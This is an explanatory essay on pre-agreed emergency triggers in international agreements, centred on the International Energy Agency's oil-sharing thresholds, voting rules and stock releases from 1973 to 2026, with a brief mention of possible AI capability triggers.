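# Pre-agreed emergency triggers in international agreements, and whether AI could have them

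## What is an emergency trigger in an international agreement?

An emergency trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that activates stronger obligations or powers once an official body finds that a stated condition holds. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the 1974 treaty behind the International Energy Agency (IEA), obliges its members to cut demand and share oil if they lose 7 per cent of their supply. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and issue non-binding advice to states. Governments could in principle write a similar rule for artificial intelligence, triggered by a dangerous capability or a serious incident.

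### The oil embargo of 1973

During the Middle East war of 1973, Arab oil producers cut production and embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and four other countries. The reference price of a barrel of oil rose from $2.59 to $11.65 by 1 January 1974.

On paper, the importing countries had a plan for this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which most industrial democracies belonged, had an oil-sharing scheme for its European members. According to the official history that the IEA published in 1994, ships and aircraft would get their fuel in full. Ninety per cent of the remaining oil would go to members automatically, in proportion to their normal consumption, and a committee would allot the other ten per cent to countries in serious economic difficulty. But the scheme could start only if the OECD's Council agreed unanimously. A government could abstain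 without blocking the decision, but a single vote against would block it.

Nobody formally proposed using the scheme, because everyone could see that unanimity was out of reach, and governments and oil companies mostly fended for themselves. This makes 1973 slightly awkward evidence against the unanimity rule, since no country cast a veto. Ulf Lantzke, the IEA's first head, thought the decisive obstacle was lack of information, and that trust in the market and fear of offending the exporters were further reasons for holding back. The second volume of the IEA's history blames years of complacent oil policy more than weak institutions. Still, a scheme that needs everyone's consent in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to work when members want different things, as these members did. The journalist Anthony Sampson recounts that in earlier talks on sharing, Japan wanted to divide oil according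 to each economy's overall needs, and the United States according to imports.

The IEA's founders concluded that a secretariat, rather than a meeting of governments, should set off the sharing system when the shortfall reached a level fixed by treaty. Governments would keep some political safeguards, but they would no longer have to agree before sharing could begin.

### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger has six parts, whether or not its drafters thought about all of them:

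- The indicator is the quantity or fact on which the trigger depends, such as oil supply or the spread of a disease.
- The threshold is the level of the indicator at which the condition holds.
- A named body makes the finding, the official determination that the indicator has reached the threshold.
- The default is what happens if that body does nothing or cannot agree.
- The consequences are the obligations, powers or money that come into force.
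- A rule for ending the emergency settles when the measures stop and who can stop them.

The OECD scheme set out the consequences of an emergency in detail but specified little else. Its indicator was an oil supply emergency that had arisen or appeared imminent, with no numerical threshold. A council had to agree unanimously that this condition was met, and without that agreement no action followed.

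A flood and cyclone programme in Bangladesh, described in the disaster finance guidance note *Being timely* (Lung 2020), has a much more complete design. One government agency forecasts river floods seven to ten days ahead, and another forecasts cyclones about 36 hours ahead. The programme combines each forecast with data on who lives in the area and how vulnerable they are to produce an index of expected impact. When the index crosses a level fixed beforehand, the Bangladesh Red Crescent launches its plan, which can include evacuation and cash grants, and an international Red Cross fund pays for it. Households received grants this way during the 2017 and 2019 floods.

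### Automatic and declared triggers

An automatic trigger's consequences follow from the finding unless a vote stops them, while a declared trigger's follow only if a person or body decides to declare an emergency. Under the OECD's rules, a single government could block action with its own vote. Under an automatic trigger, that government would need enough allies to halt a process that had already begun. Clarke and Dercon's 2016 book *Dull Disasters?*, which argued for financing disaster relief before disasters strike, favours largely automated triggers because they shift the default away from bureaucratic inaction.

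Most real triggers combine automatic rules with human judgement. Lung recommends automation wherever possible, but wants to leave room for human judgement when the data are inaccurate or the situation is unusually complex. African Risk Capacity, the African Union's drought insurance scheme, uses both. It estimates from rainfall data how many people will need food aid, and a payout falls due when the estimate passes a set number. But a government can buy the insurance only if it has an approved plan for the money, and it must submit a second, more detailed plan when a payout is near. The IEA's founders also combined the two, using a technical finding backed by political safeguards.

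Declared triggers also tend towards the middle, because a declaration can have consequences that no legal duty requires. The WHO can only recommend measures to states, but governments treat its emergency declarations as authoritative in practice, as the political scientists Kreuder-Sonnen and Hanrieder (2014) point out in *The WHO's new emergency powers*.

### Where to put the threshold

There is a standard piece of decision theory for this, which Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace to a 1952 paper on weather forecasting. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that action would avert, and p the probability of the emergency. Acting costs C whether or not the emergency comes. Not acting costs L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper whenever

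p > C/L

Suppose emergency measures cost 10 and would avert a loss of 200. Acting is better than waiting if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of 10/200, or 5 per cent. At 8 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 16, so it is better to spend the 10. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is 6, so it is better to wait.

L is only the loss that the measures would prevent. If the emergency would do 200 of damage and the measures would prevent half of it, L is 100 and the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. This matters for slow institutions, because measures that start late usually prevent less.

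In international emergencies, L is often the least certain of the three numbers. If it could be anything from 100 to 400, the threshold could be anything from 10 per cent down to 2.5 per cent. A decision-maker who cares about average cost should use the average L, assuming that the size of the loss is independent of whether the emergency happens. This gives rare catastrophes a lot of weight. If there is a 95 per cent chance that L is 200 and a 5 per cent chance that it is 4,000, the average is 390. The threshold is then about 2.6 per cent, roughly half the 5 per cent that would apply if L were certain to be 200.

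The rule also shows why governments can reasonably disagree about whether to act on the same forecast. If acting costs each country 10, one that stands to lose 50 should wait until the probability passes 20 per cent, while one that stands to lose 1,000 should act at 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, only the second wants to act. Better forecasts won't resolve this disagreement. If an agreement has a single threshold, the parties have to choose it beforehand, and it will be too high or too low for some of them.

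### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm means triggering when the emergency measures were not needed, and a missed alarm means failing to trigger when they were. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed ones. Following the cost-loss rule can mean accepting many false alarms. Suppose that acting costs C = 10, the loss it averts is L = 200, and the probability of that loss is 5 per cent on each of twenty occasions. Acting every time costs 200 and averts, on average, one loss of 200, so the policy breaks even although an average of nineteen of the twenty alarms are false.

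People may stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. They put the cost of sending six villagers up a hill at $60 and the value of three sheep at $600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10 per cent, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith then assume that people comply more when the warning threshold is higher, because there are fewer false alarms. In their simplest version, where acting costs little relative to the loss and every forecast probability is equally common, this raises the best threshold from near zero to about 58 per cent.

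I wouldn't apply that result to treaties, because it comes from an assumed compliance curve, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relation is poorly understood. When they model rare events and users with little patience for false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5 per cent of the expected cost, because near-certain forecasts are so rare. International emergencies seem closer to this second case. The tornado survey by Howard and colleagues also suggests that people can tolerate many false alarms. About 70 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, yet 80 per cent of the nearly 500 Texan firms surveyed said they would respond to an ordinary warning in ways classed as active, though what firms say they would do is weaker evidence than what they have done.

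The same survey gives a reason to be wary of yes-or-no alarms. If a warning stated a probability instead, 19 per cent of firms would respond actively at a probability of 25 per cent, 51 per cent at even odds and 84 per cent at certainty. Firms, like states, have different costs and different amounts to lose, and a single warning hides these differences.

### Why agree in advance?

The most obvious reason to agree on triggers in advance is speed. Lung attributes delays of weeks or months in the responses to the Horn of Africa drought of 2011 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 partly to slow political decision-making and the lack of comprehensive plans. The UN's disaster risk office also holds that acting before a predicted disaster works best when the parties have already agreed on activities, triggers and decision rules, so that money can move quickly (UNDRR, 2025). Most of these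 arguments come from organisations that promote such schemes, and Lung claims only "some evidence" that early response is cheaper.

Agreeing beforehand also avoids some of the bargaining during a crisis. A government can accept a fair formula more easily before an embargo, when it doesn't know whether it will be the one short of oil, than during one, when it can see who would gain and lose. A post on the World Bank's development blog makes the related point that clear triggers for disaster aid leave less room for procrastination and strategic behaviour after the event.

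I think the third reason, that some measures must be prepared well before they are needed, is the most underrated. In 1973 Europe had about 70 days' supply of oil in stock, against a recommended 90, and the OECD lacked the data to run a sharing system even if its members had wanted one. A trigger gives governments a reason to build the stocks and collect the data, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Nepal had preparedness plans before the 2015 earthquake, but the response was still slow, partly because the logistics that the plans assumed did not exist.

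### What can go wrong

Crises often don't match the rule written for them. The OECD scheme covered only Europe, but the producers embargoed the United States. Lung lists imprecision and inflexibility among the standard drawbacks of planning ahead, and adds that people who expect a trigger to protect them may take more risks or give up their own precautions, which leaves them worse off than before if the trigger fails.

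The parties may also hide or distort the indicator, and no choice of threshold helps if the body making the finding cannot observe it. A state that would lose trade or take on obligations to others because of a finding has a motive to withhold the evidence. Under the health regulations in force until the 2000s, the WHO could publish information about an outbreak only with the consent of the country concerned. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) recounts in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that China withheld substantial information about its outbreaks during the 2003 SARS epidemic, and was legally entitled to do so.

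Kreuder-Sonnen's main concern, by contrast, is that emergency powers may outlast the emergency. He argues that international organisations sometimes take on powers in a crisis that they don't normally have, justify this by necessity, and then keep them. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze suspects' assets. Much of this came from a treaty that only a minority of states had ratified. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but now it was in effect making law for all states, with no end date. It did so again in 2004, 2014 and 2017. The WHO issued travel warnings during SARS without a mandate, and in 2005 its members wrote much of that new authority into the regulations.

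He gives several reasons for this ratchet. Powerful states usually support the new powers, or at least tolerate them. Reversing a decision takes broad agreement, so a few beneficiaries can block the reversal. And international law is loose enough that a precedent can become a rule.

The 2019 article doesn't measure how often this happens. Kreuder-Sonnen picked his cases to show that the pattern exists in very different organisations, and he calls it a tendency without claiming it is inevitable. His *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, on the website E-International Relations, summarises a later book that includes cases where such powers were cut back. European judges and human rights campaigners forced the Security Council to give more protection to people on its terrorism blacklists, and a backlash over the WHO's handling of swine flu led to new limits on the organisation's authority.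 He argues that emergency powers survive when their defenders can persuade others that the powers are proportionate to the threat.

I think these cases support triggers at least as much as they count against them. The WHO had no emergency rule to follow during SARS, so it improvised, and Kreuder-Sonnen himself names the lack of "emergency constitutions" as part of the problem. A trigger with fixed consequences would limit what an organisation can do in a crisis as well as authorise it to act. The Security Council is harder to reconcile with this view because it did have a trigger. The UN Charter requires it to determine that a threat to the peace exists before it uses its strongest powers. It made that determination and then went further than the Charter had been thought to allow. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen's *WHO decides on the exception* also describes an emergency trap, in which having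 emergency powers gives an organisation more reason to treat the next problem as an emergency too.

The Security Council's orders lacked the sixth part of a trigger, a rule for ending it. The orders stayed in force because any permanent member could veto their repeal. If they had expired unless the Council renewed them, the states that wanted to keep them would have needed enough votes to renew them.

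## How does the International Energy Agency's oil-sharing trigger work?

The treaty behind the IEA, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, has a rule for each of the six parts of a trigger, including the end of the emergency. The IEA's staff, the Secretariat, make the finding that there is an emergency. Demand cuts and oil sharing then follow unless a large majority of governments votes to stop them. The IEA calls this the Emergency Sharing System. It is separate from a collective action, in which members agree case by case to release oil from their stocks, as they did in March 2026.

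### The stockholding duty

Each member must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports (imports minus exports), whether or not there is an emergency. The IEA currently bases this on average daily net imports in the previous calendar year, so a country that imported a net 1 million barrels a day last year must hold at least 90 million barrels this year. Net exporters have no such duty. The requirement was originally 60 days, and the Governing Board, on which every member government sits, raised it in steps to 90 by January 1980.

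Governments have a lot of freedom in how they comply. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, the United States holds government stocks, Germany has a special agency for holding stocks, and the United Kingdom requires oil companies to hold them. Companies' ordinary commercial stocks also count, as does oil stored abroad if the host government has guaranteed access to it in a crisis.

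Members cannot use all of their ninety days of stocks. Some of the oil in a tank lies below the outlet, and refineries need a certain amount to keep running, so members deduct 10 per cent from their total. *Supplement to Volumes I, II & III* (Bamberger, 2004) recounts Italy's attempt in 1999 to deduct only 5 per cent, on the grounds that it could recover nearly everything in its tanks. The Secretariat accepted that the unrecoverable oil in tanks probably came to less than 5 per cent across the membership, but concluded that the oil industry's minimum operating needs were far above 10 per cent, even in an emergency. Most members of the working group on the question wanted to keep the 10 per cent, which they regarded as a political compromise, and Italy gave up in 2001. The General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, had earlier called the reserve figure misleading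 in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981).

Members as a group have usually held far more oil than required. Their stocks peaked at 193 days of net imports in 1986 and were still at 156 days in 2003. Some countries nevertheless fell short, and the Board responded mildly. In 2001 it decided to report those countries to the next meeting of ministers.

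### The thresholds

The treaty has two thresholds for the group as a whole. If members together lose at least 7 per cent of their supply, each must cut its own consumption by 7 per cent. If they lose at least 12 per cent, each must cut by 10 per cent. In both cases they also share the available oil. A country must make the cut even if its own supply has not fallen.

Each percentage is the loss of daily supply as a share of average daily consumption over a base period, which is the latest four quarters with a one-quarter delay for collecting data. The base period stays fixed while emergency measures are in force. Without that rule, lower consumption during the emergency would gradually reduce the average and make the shortage look smaller.

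Oil prices play no part in the oil-sharing trigger. The IEA (2012) says they do not trigger its collective actions either, because prices can rise without a loss of supply and the response is meant to replace missing oil.

A single member can also qualify for help if lost oil supplies would cut its own consumption by more than 7 per cent. This separate threshold exists because an embargo on one small importer might barely change the group's total. The member has to absorb the first 7 per cent itself, and the other members make up the rest in proportion to their consumption, by whatever means they choose. The same rule can apply to a major region of a country if its oil market is poorly connected to the rest of the country's.

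All these thresholds cover losses that a country or the group "sustains or can reasonably be expected to sustain". Including expected losses matters because tankers already at sea keep arriving for weeks after exports stop, so a trigger based only on recorded losses would start oil-sharing late.

Members choose their own ways of cutting demand, such as lower speed limits, driving bans or fuel rationing, and must have a programme ready at all times. The effect of these measures is hard to predict. In 2003 the Secretariat told the Board that a combination of them could save up to 15 per cent of daily fuel consumption, but the IEA's *Demand Restraint Measures* cautions that formally adopting measures doesn't mean oil use will fall.

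A further threshold covers long emergencies. Once members' obligations to draw on their reserves add up to half of the required stocks, the Secretariat makes another finding. A committee then proposes further measures, which take effect only if the Board approves them by a special majority. The treaty's response is therefore automatic at 7 and 12 per cent, but requires a new political agreement when stocks are running down.

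### How the Secretariat calculates the loss

Applying the 7 per cent threshold takes a good deal of estimation, as Richard Scott's official history of the IEA shows. The Secretariat has to compare the group's "normal supplies" with its "disrupted supplies". It can calculate normal supplies from ordinary monthly statistics on the group's consumption in the base period, but it has to estimate disrupted supplies, which are what the group will have during the emergency.

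If companies and governments have sent in their detailed emergency questionnaires, the Secretariat uses those. Otherwise, it starts from the last supply forecast made before the crisis. It then estimates how much oil the world has lost, using whatever it can learn from governments, diplomats and the oil industry, and assumes that the group loses the same proportion as everyone else.

In an invented example, the group normally consumes 40 million barrels a day, and a war removes 8 per cent of the world's supply. If the earlier forecast of the group's supply was also 40 million, the group will now have 36.8 million, which is 8 per cent below normal, so the condition holds. If the forecast was 41 million, the group will have about 37.7 million, which is only 5.7 per cent below normal, so the condition fails. A 2.5 per cent difference between forecasts made before the war therefore determines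 whether the condition holds.

The underlying data have also had problems. The GAO found data errors in the system in 1981, although the US Departments of Energy and Justice replied that a test the year before had shown that the system worked. Bamberger records that in a 1995 test, 46 per cent of oil supplies belonged to companies that did not report directly to the IEA, up from 39 per cent during the Gulf crisis of the early 1990s. Their figures have to come through national governments.

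The trigger also depends on a judgement about what caused the shortage. As written, the treaty gives the Secretariat no choice, since it "shall make a finding" when the loss reaches the threshold. But in June 1980, at the Board's request, the Secretariat's head, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to governments to explain which cases the system was meant for. He included politically or economically motivated export cuts, wars and major natural disasters. He excluded normal market fluctuations, ordinary operational difficulties, strikes, and any shortage that seemed likely to end soon. The Board then wrote this interpretation into the IEA's emergency manual.

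The exception for short-lived shortages is sensible, since a procedure that can take more than three weeks is little use against a two-week interruption. But it also gives the Secretariat wide discretion. The treaty allows the Secretariat to act early if it expects a shortage, and Lantzke's letter allows it to hold back if it expects a recovery, so two competent officials with the same data could easily disagree about whether to act.

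### From finding to action

Once the Secretariat has made a finding, the default is activation. Article 19 sets a deadline for each step:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat reports its finding | – | 0 |
| The Management Committee, made up of senior officials from each member, meets to check the data | 48 hours | 2 |
| The Committee reports to the Governing Board | 48 hours | 4 |
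| The Board meets | 48 hours | 6 |
| The Board's time to block or change the measures runs out | 48 hours | 8 |
| Members put the measures into effect | 15 days | 23 |

Scott's total is 24 days, perhaps because he counts the day of the finding. He calls 24 days the worst case, and a unanimous Board could act on the first day.

The Board can cancel the measures, activate only part of them or change the deadline, but each requires a special majority. Every country has three general votes, and another 100 votes are divided according to oil consumption, with 42 going to the United States and 14 to Japan. Under the treaty as amended in 2022, thirty countries share 190 votes. Blocking the group measures requires 60 per cent of all votes, or 114, and 68 of the 90 general votes, which means at least 23 countries.

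Any eight countries, however small, can therefore prevent the others from blocking the measures. Four can do so if they have enough votes. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain together have 77, which leaves the other members one vote short of the 114 needed. The United States alone can neither block the measures nor prevent the others from blocking them. According to the first volume of the IEA's history, the founders wanted to ensure that neither the United States nor the European Communities as a group could stop the trigger without substantial support from others.

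Help for a single country is even harder to block. Blocking it takes 81 general votes, or 27 of the 30 countries, and oil consumption doesn't count, so an embargoed country needs only three allies. The founders thought this case needed extra protection because the other members would have less of a stake in it. They originally required only two allies, but the Board raised the number to three in 1980 because a growing membership had made allies easier to find.

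If a shortage meets more than one condition, the Board has to vote on each separately. Suppose the group has lost 8 per cent of its oil and one member has lost a third. Twenty-three governments with enough votes could cancel the general cuts, but they would still owe oil to the worst-hit country unless four more governments joined them in a second vote. If the Board blocks a measure, an ordinary majority can reverse that decision at any time.

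These numbers change as countries join. In February 2026, ministers invited Colombia to become the 33rd member (IEA, 2026). Norway is a member under a separate agreement, has no votes in the table, and decides in each emergency whether to contribute oil. The founders calculated the consumption votes from 1973 figures, and as of 1994 the IEA had never formally reviewed them. The 2022 table still gives South Korea one consumption vote, the same as Switzerland.

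The Board almost never holds formal votes. Its chair looks for consensus, and a government that can see it would lose a vote usually gives way. The voting rules still matter because they determine which governments would lose.

### When the Secretariat makes no finding

Any member can ask the Secretariat for a finding, as Sweden did in 1979. If the Secretariat makes no finding within 72 hours, Article 21 allows that member to take its case to the Management Committee and then to the Board. On this route the default is reversed, and emergency measures take effect only if the Board decides, by an ordinary majority, that the conditions for them exist. An ordinary majority requires 60 per cent of all the votes and at least half of the general votes cast.

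The Secretariat's finding can decide whether oil is shared, even if no government changes its position. Suppose 12 governments with 70 votes want to share oil, and 18 governments with 120 votes don't. If the Secretariat has made a finding, the measures go ahead, because the opponents are five countries short of the 23 they need to block them. If it hasn't, the measures fail, because the supporters are 44 votes short.

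The 60 per cent requirement applies to all votes, not just those cast, so abstaining makes it harder to block the measures after a finding and harder to start them without one.

Most of what is automatic in the system depends on a small group of officials being willing to make the initial finding, which is probably the weakest point in the design. They are international civil servants, but the Board appoints their Executive Director, and the treaty makes the staff answerable to the IEA's governing bodies. A government that doesn't want to share oil has good reason to press its case before there is a finding, while inaction is still the default.

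### Who owes oil to whom

When the group trigger takes effect, the treaty gives each member a "supply right", the amount of oil it is entitled to during the emergency. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Reduce each country's normal consumption by the required 7 or 10 per cent. This is its permitted consumption.
2. Add up the permitted consumption of all the members and subtract the oil that the group actually has. The remainder is the group's shortfall.
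3. Divide the shortfall among the members in proportion to the reserves they are required to hold.
4. Subtract each country's share of the shortfall from its permitted consumption. The result is its supply right.

A country with more oil than its supply right owes the difference to the others, and a country with less is entitled to receive it.

Take a group with two members. Country A consumes 10 million barrels a day, produces 6 million and imports 4 million. Country B consumes 5 million and imports all of it. An embargo then cuts B's imports by 1.5 million, which is 10 per cent of the group's consumption. In millions of barrels a day:

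| | A | B | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Supply after the embargo | 10 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Permitted consumption (7 per cent cut) | 9.3 | 4.65 | 13.95 |
| Share of the shortfall, met from reserves | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Supply right | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.5 |
| Oil owed or due | owes 0.9 | receives 0.9 | – |

A's and B's shares of the shortfall are in a ratio of 4 to 5 because the reserve duty depends on net imports, which are 4 million barrels a day for A and 5 million for B.

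A loses no oil to the embargo but gives away 0.9 million barrels a day. Its consumers go without 0.7 million, and its reserves supply the other 0.2 million. B loses 1.5 million and gets 0.9 million back, for a net loss of 0.6 million. A therefore gives up 9 per cent of its normal consumption and B gives up 12 per cent. Without sharing, A would have lost nothing and B would have lost 30 per cent.

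In the 1970s the United States had a large oil industry of its own, so it was more like A than B. The GAO's auditors concluded that the country would have to send oil to other members in most emergencies, but would benefit if it were the target of an embargo, as it was in 1973. The State Department disagreed, saying that the United States would owe nothing in certain cases that didn't involve an embargo.

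A and B must hold 810 million barrels between them. After a loss of this size, they would draw 0.45 million barrels a day and take 900 days to use half. If the group lost 30 per cent of its supply instead, it would have to cut demand by 10 per cent, and the remaining shortfall would be 3 million barrels a day. Half the reserves would be gone in 135 days, and the Board would then have to agree on what to do next.

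The single-country rule divides the loss differently. Suppose B loses only 0.9 million barrels a day. That is 6 per cent of the group's consumption, so the group trigger doesn't apply, but it is 18 per cent of B's. B absorbs the first 7 per cent, or 0.35 million, and A owes it the remaining 0.55 million. A can take the whole amount from its reserves instead of cutting its own demand.

### Moving the oil

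Supply rights are only calculated amounts, and companies own most of the actual oil, so the system relies on companies to volunteer. They first rearrange their own deliveries based on what each country owes or is due. If that isn't enough, the IEA asks for specific offers and matches sellers with buyers, in a cycle that repeats every month. Governments order companies to deliver oil only if the voluntary offers fall short.

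B has to pay for the 0.9 million barrels. The treaty bases the price on comparable commercial transactions, and the Board's early guidelines were also meant to prevent abnormal profits. Governments and companies became uncomfortable with this, partly because they doubted that companies would volunteer oil for less than they could get elsewhere. By 1994, the rules had the buyer and seller negotiate the price on market terms.

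Members rehearsed the oil-sharing system in a 1998 exercise that escalated to a simulated supply loss of more than 7 per cent. The IEA judged the exercise a success, although some companies and governments felt that it hadn't adequately tested important procedures.

The treaty has no formal penalties for a country that doesn't do its part, but it has an indirect one, because the formula assumes that everyone has complied. If B fails to cut its demand by 7 per cent, its supply right stays at 4.4 million barrels and it gets no extra oil to cover the difference. The same applies if it never built up the required stocks. This gives countries that expect to receive oil a good reason to comply. It gives much less reason to A, which has to give up oil it already has. Scott's IEA history argues that members would comply anyway because a serious breach could bring down a system that protects them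 all. That argument is weakest for a country like A, which can cover 60 per cent of its consumption from its own wells.

### Ending the emergency

The Secretariat repeats its calculation every month while the system is running. If it finds that the loss has fallen below the threshold, or can reasonably be expected to, that finding starts a second set of deadlines. Any member can ask the Secretariat to make such a finding. Once it is made, the Management Committee has 72 hours to meet and 48 more to report, and the Board has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to decide. The measures then end unless a special majority votes to keep some or all of them.

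Governments can also end the measures without the Secretariat, but this takes the same special majority as blocking them at the start. Eight countries could therefore keep the group measures going even if the other 22 wanted to end them. The measures have no expiry date. These rules protect countries that are still short of oil from partners who have lost patience, but the cuts could outlast the shortage if the Secretariat were slow to recognise that it was over.

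## Why has the oil-sharing trigger never been used, and what do members do instead?

IEA members have never activated the Emergency Sharing System. When Sweden asked them to in 1979, too few governments supported the request. Over the next few years, members built a looser system for releasing oil stocks by agreement. They have released stocks together six times, most recently in March 2026, after a war stopped most tankers from passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

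### Sweden's request in 1979

Iran's oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978, during the revolution. By March 1979 the Secretariat judged that the loss was serious but too small to trigger oil sharing for the whole group. The Governing Board warned that supply could fall about 2 million barrels a day short of demand, or roughly 5 per cent of members' consumption. On those figures, the threshold for group-wide sharing was about 2.8 million barrels a day.

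A supply gap of 5 per cent did a lot of harm, partly because buyers who fear a shortage bid up the price of the oil that is still arriving. By late 1979 oil cost $25 to $30 a barrel, double the price at the start of the year, and the IEA's official history records severe economic damage in member countries. Neither the price rise nor the damage counted towards the trigger, which depended on how much oil was missing.

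The Board improvised in March 1979, when members agreed to cut their combined demand by 2 million barrels a day. This was a political commitment with no legal force, and it set no figure for any individual country. The history attributes the agreement's limited effect to both features. Without national figures, nobody could hold a government to account for how much it saved.

Some members had individually lost more than 7 per cent of their supply. Sweden was the only member in the IEA's first twenty years to formally request the help that the treaty promises in that situation. The Board took up the case in late May, straight after a meeting of energy ministers. It found too little support for activating the system and told the Secretariat to look further into the shortage and consult the oil companies. The Secretariat attributed the shortage to a severe winter, reduced Soviet deliveries,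 price controls and technical problems. In June several large oil companies said they were willing to consider helping. The causes of the shortage then eased, and Sweden no longer needed help under the treaty.

Sweden seems to have had a good claim under the treaty, because the threshold for a single country depends on how much oil it has lost, not on why. But other governments had some reason to hesitate. If the price controls were Sweden's own, companies would have sent their oil to countries that paid more, and the other members would have been making up for a shortage caused by Swedish policy.

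The procedure also worked against Sweden. The history mentions no finding by the Secretariat and cites Article 21, which applies when there is none. Sweden therefore had to win 60 per cent of all the votes, whereas two allies would have been enough after a finding.

The crisis entered a second phase in autumn 1980, when war between Iraq and Iran took about 4 million barrels a day off the market and prices rose to around $40 a barrel. In December ministers agreed to draw on stocks, even below the 90-day level. They also agreed to discourage companies from buying at very high prices and to correct severe imbalances between countries informally. They acknowledged that one purpose of these measures was to keep any member from reaching the point where it could justify using the single-country trigger. Turkey, which was also short of oil, got consultations instead of a formal procedure, and more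 oil reached it by pipeline in January 1981.

### How members changed the rules

Ulf Lantzke's letter of 2 June 1980, written about a year after Sweden's request, listed the kinds of shortage that could set off the trigger. Most of Sweden's case would have failed under it. Technical problems look like the "ordinary operational difficulties" that the letter excludes, and it also rules out shortages that seem likely to end soon. A severe winter raises demand but doesn't interrupt supply. The official history doesn't connect the letter with Sweden, so the fit may be a coincidence. The letter narrowed the trigger without amending the treaty. Since 1980, a country in Sweden's position has had to show the cause of its shortage as well as the size.

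Members also wanted a response to losses below 7 per cent. Officials called such a loss a "mini-crisis", a "sub-crisis" or a "creeping crisis". On 10 December 1981 the Board decided that it must meet promptly in a significant supply disruption and consider what to do. It listed the likely measures, none of them compulsory, such as restricting consumption, switching to other fuels, raising domestic production and releasing stocks.

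A decision of 11 July 1984 put stocks at the centre of this system. The Secretariat had argued, with good reason, that oil from stocks adds to supply at once, reassures buyers who might otherwise panic, and has already been paid for by governments before the crisis begins. Demand cuts, by contrast, add to the economic harm the crisis is already causing.

The 1984 procedure begins when the Board's chair determines that a significant net loss of world oil supply exists or is imminent. The Board must then meet, and governments consult on how much each could release. All are committed to helping restore the balance between supply and demand, but each decides for itself what to contribute.

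This differs from the treaty's trigger in two ways. First, it uses the world's oil supply as its indicator rather than the group's own, and it has no numerical threshold. Second, the default is inaction, because members release nothing until they agree to. The history acknowledges that this gives up the "fail-safe" the founders wanted after 1973, but notes that every member has promised to act and that the Emergency Sharing System remains available for the worst disruptions.

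In February 1995, the Board weakened the second part of that answer. It agreed that even when a loss reached 7 per cent, it would normally first give stock releases and demand cuts time to take full effect, and would turn to oil sharing only if necessary. It also told the Secretariat to give "full consideration" to any such releases and cuts when reporting on whether a loss had reached the threshold.

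That instruction could make the threshold very hard to reach. Suppose the group loses 9 per cent of its supply, and members plan to release stocks worth 4 per cent. If the Secretariat counts the planned release as supply, the loss is only 5 per cent and it makes no finding. The IEA described the 1995 decision as a policy that left the treaty's legal terms unchanged, so the Secretariat must still make a finding when the condition is met. But it now knows that the governments it works for would rather try other measures first.

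### The six collective actions

Members have agreed on these releases:

| Date | Cause | Amount | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, mostly from stocks | Activated on the day the air campaign began, five and a half months after Iraq invaded Kuwait |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels | 4 days after the storm reached Louisiana |
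| June 2011 | Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels | About 4 months |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels | 5 days |
| April 2022 | The same war | 120 million barrels | About 5 weeks |
| March 2026 | War in the Middle East | 400 million barrels | 11 days |

Members can act fast without an automatic trigger. In 2005, March 2022 and 2026, they reached agreement well within the 24 days that the treaty's procedure can take. They were much slower in 1990 and 2011.

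In 1990 the delay was mostly deliberate. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the UN embargo that followed removed 4.3 million barrels a day from the market, and about two-thirds of that loss directly affected IEA countries. Spot prices doubled in two months. But Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and other producers raised their output, and in August the Board concluded that there was enough oil and no need for emergency measures. It didn't treat high prices as a reason to act, whereas in December 1980 ministers had openly aimed to relieve pressure on prices.

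On 11 January 1991, a few days before the UN's deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, the Board adopted a contingency plan to make 2.5 million barrels a day available if fighting broke out. The plan gave each country a specific figure, which fixed the main fault of the 1979 agreement. The United States would supply 1.125 million barrels a day from stocks and Japan 350,000, while Spain and Sweden would contribute by cutting demand. Finland, France and Iceland took part although they weren't members.

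The Board left activation to the Executive Director, Helga Steeg, who had to consult governments first. She activated the plan by formal notice on 17 January, the day the air campaign began, and the measures were to take effect within 15 days. The Board met again on 28 January to review the plan and ended it on 6 March, less than a week after the fighting stopped.

This plan was effectively a small trigger, with its own condition, an official to decide whether that condition had been met, and fixed consequences for each country. It was much easier to specify than a permanent rule because governments wrote it for one crisis, when they could already see what the emergency was likely to be. But this approach required a few months' warning, which members didn't have in 2026.

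### The 2026 oil crisis

The war in the Middle East began on 28 February 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through the strait had fallen to less than a tenth of their pre-war level. The IEA's Executive Director, Fatih Birol, called an extraordinary meeting of members on 10 March. The next day all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available (IEA, 2026). That was more than double the 182.7 million barrels of the two 2022 actions combined, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*.

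Members set no common deadline, and each would release oil over a period that suited its national circumstances. In mid-March, the IEA (2026) reported that members in Asia and Oceania would release oil immediately and those in the Americas and Europe would start at the end of the month.

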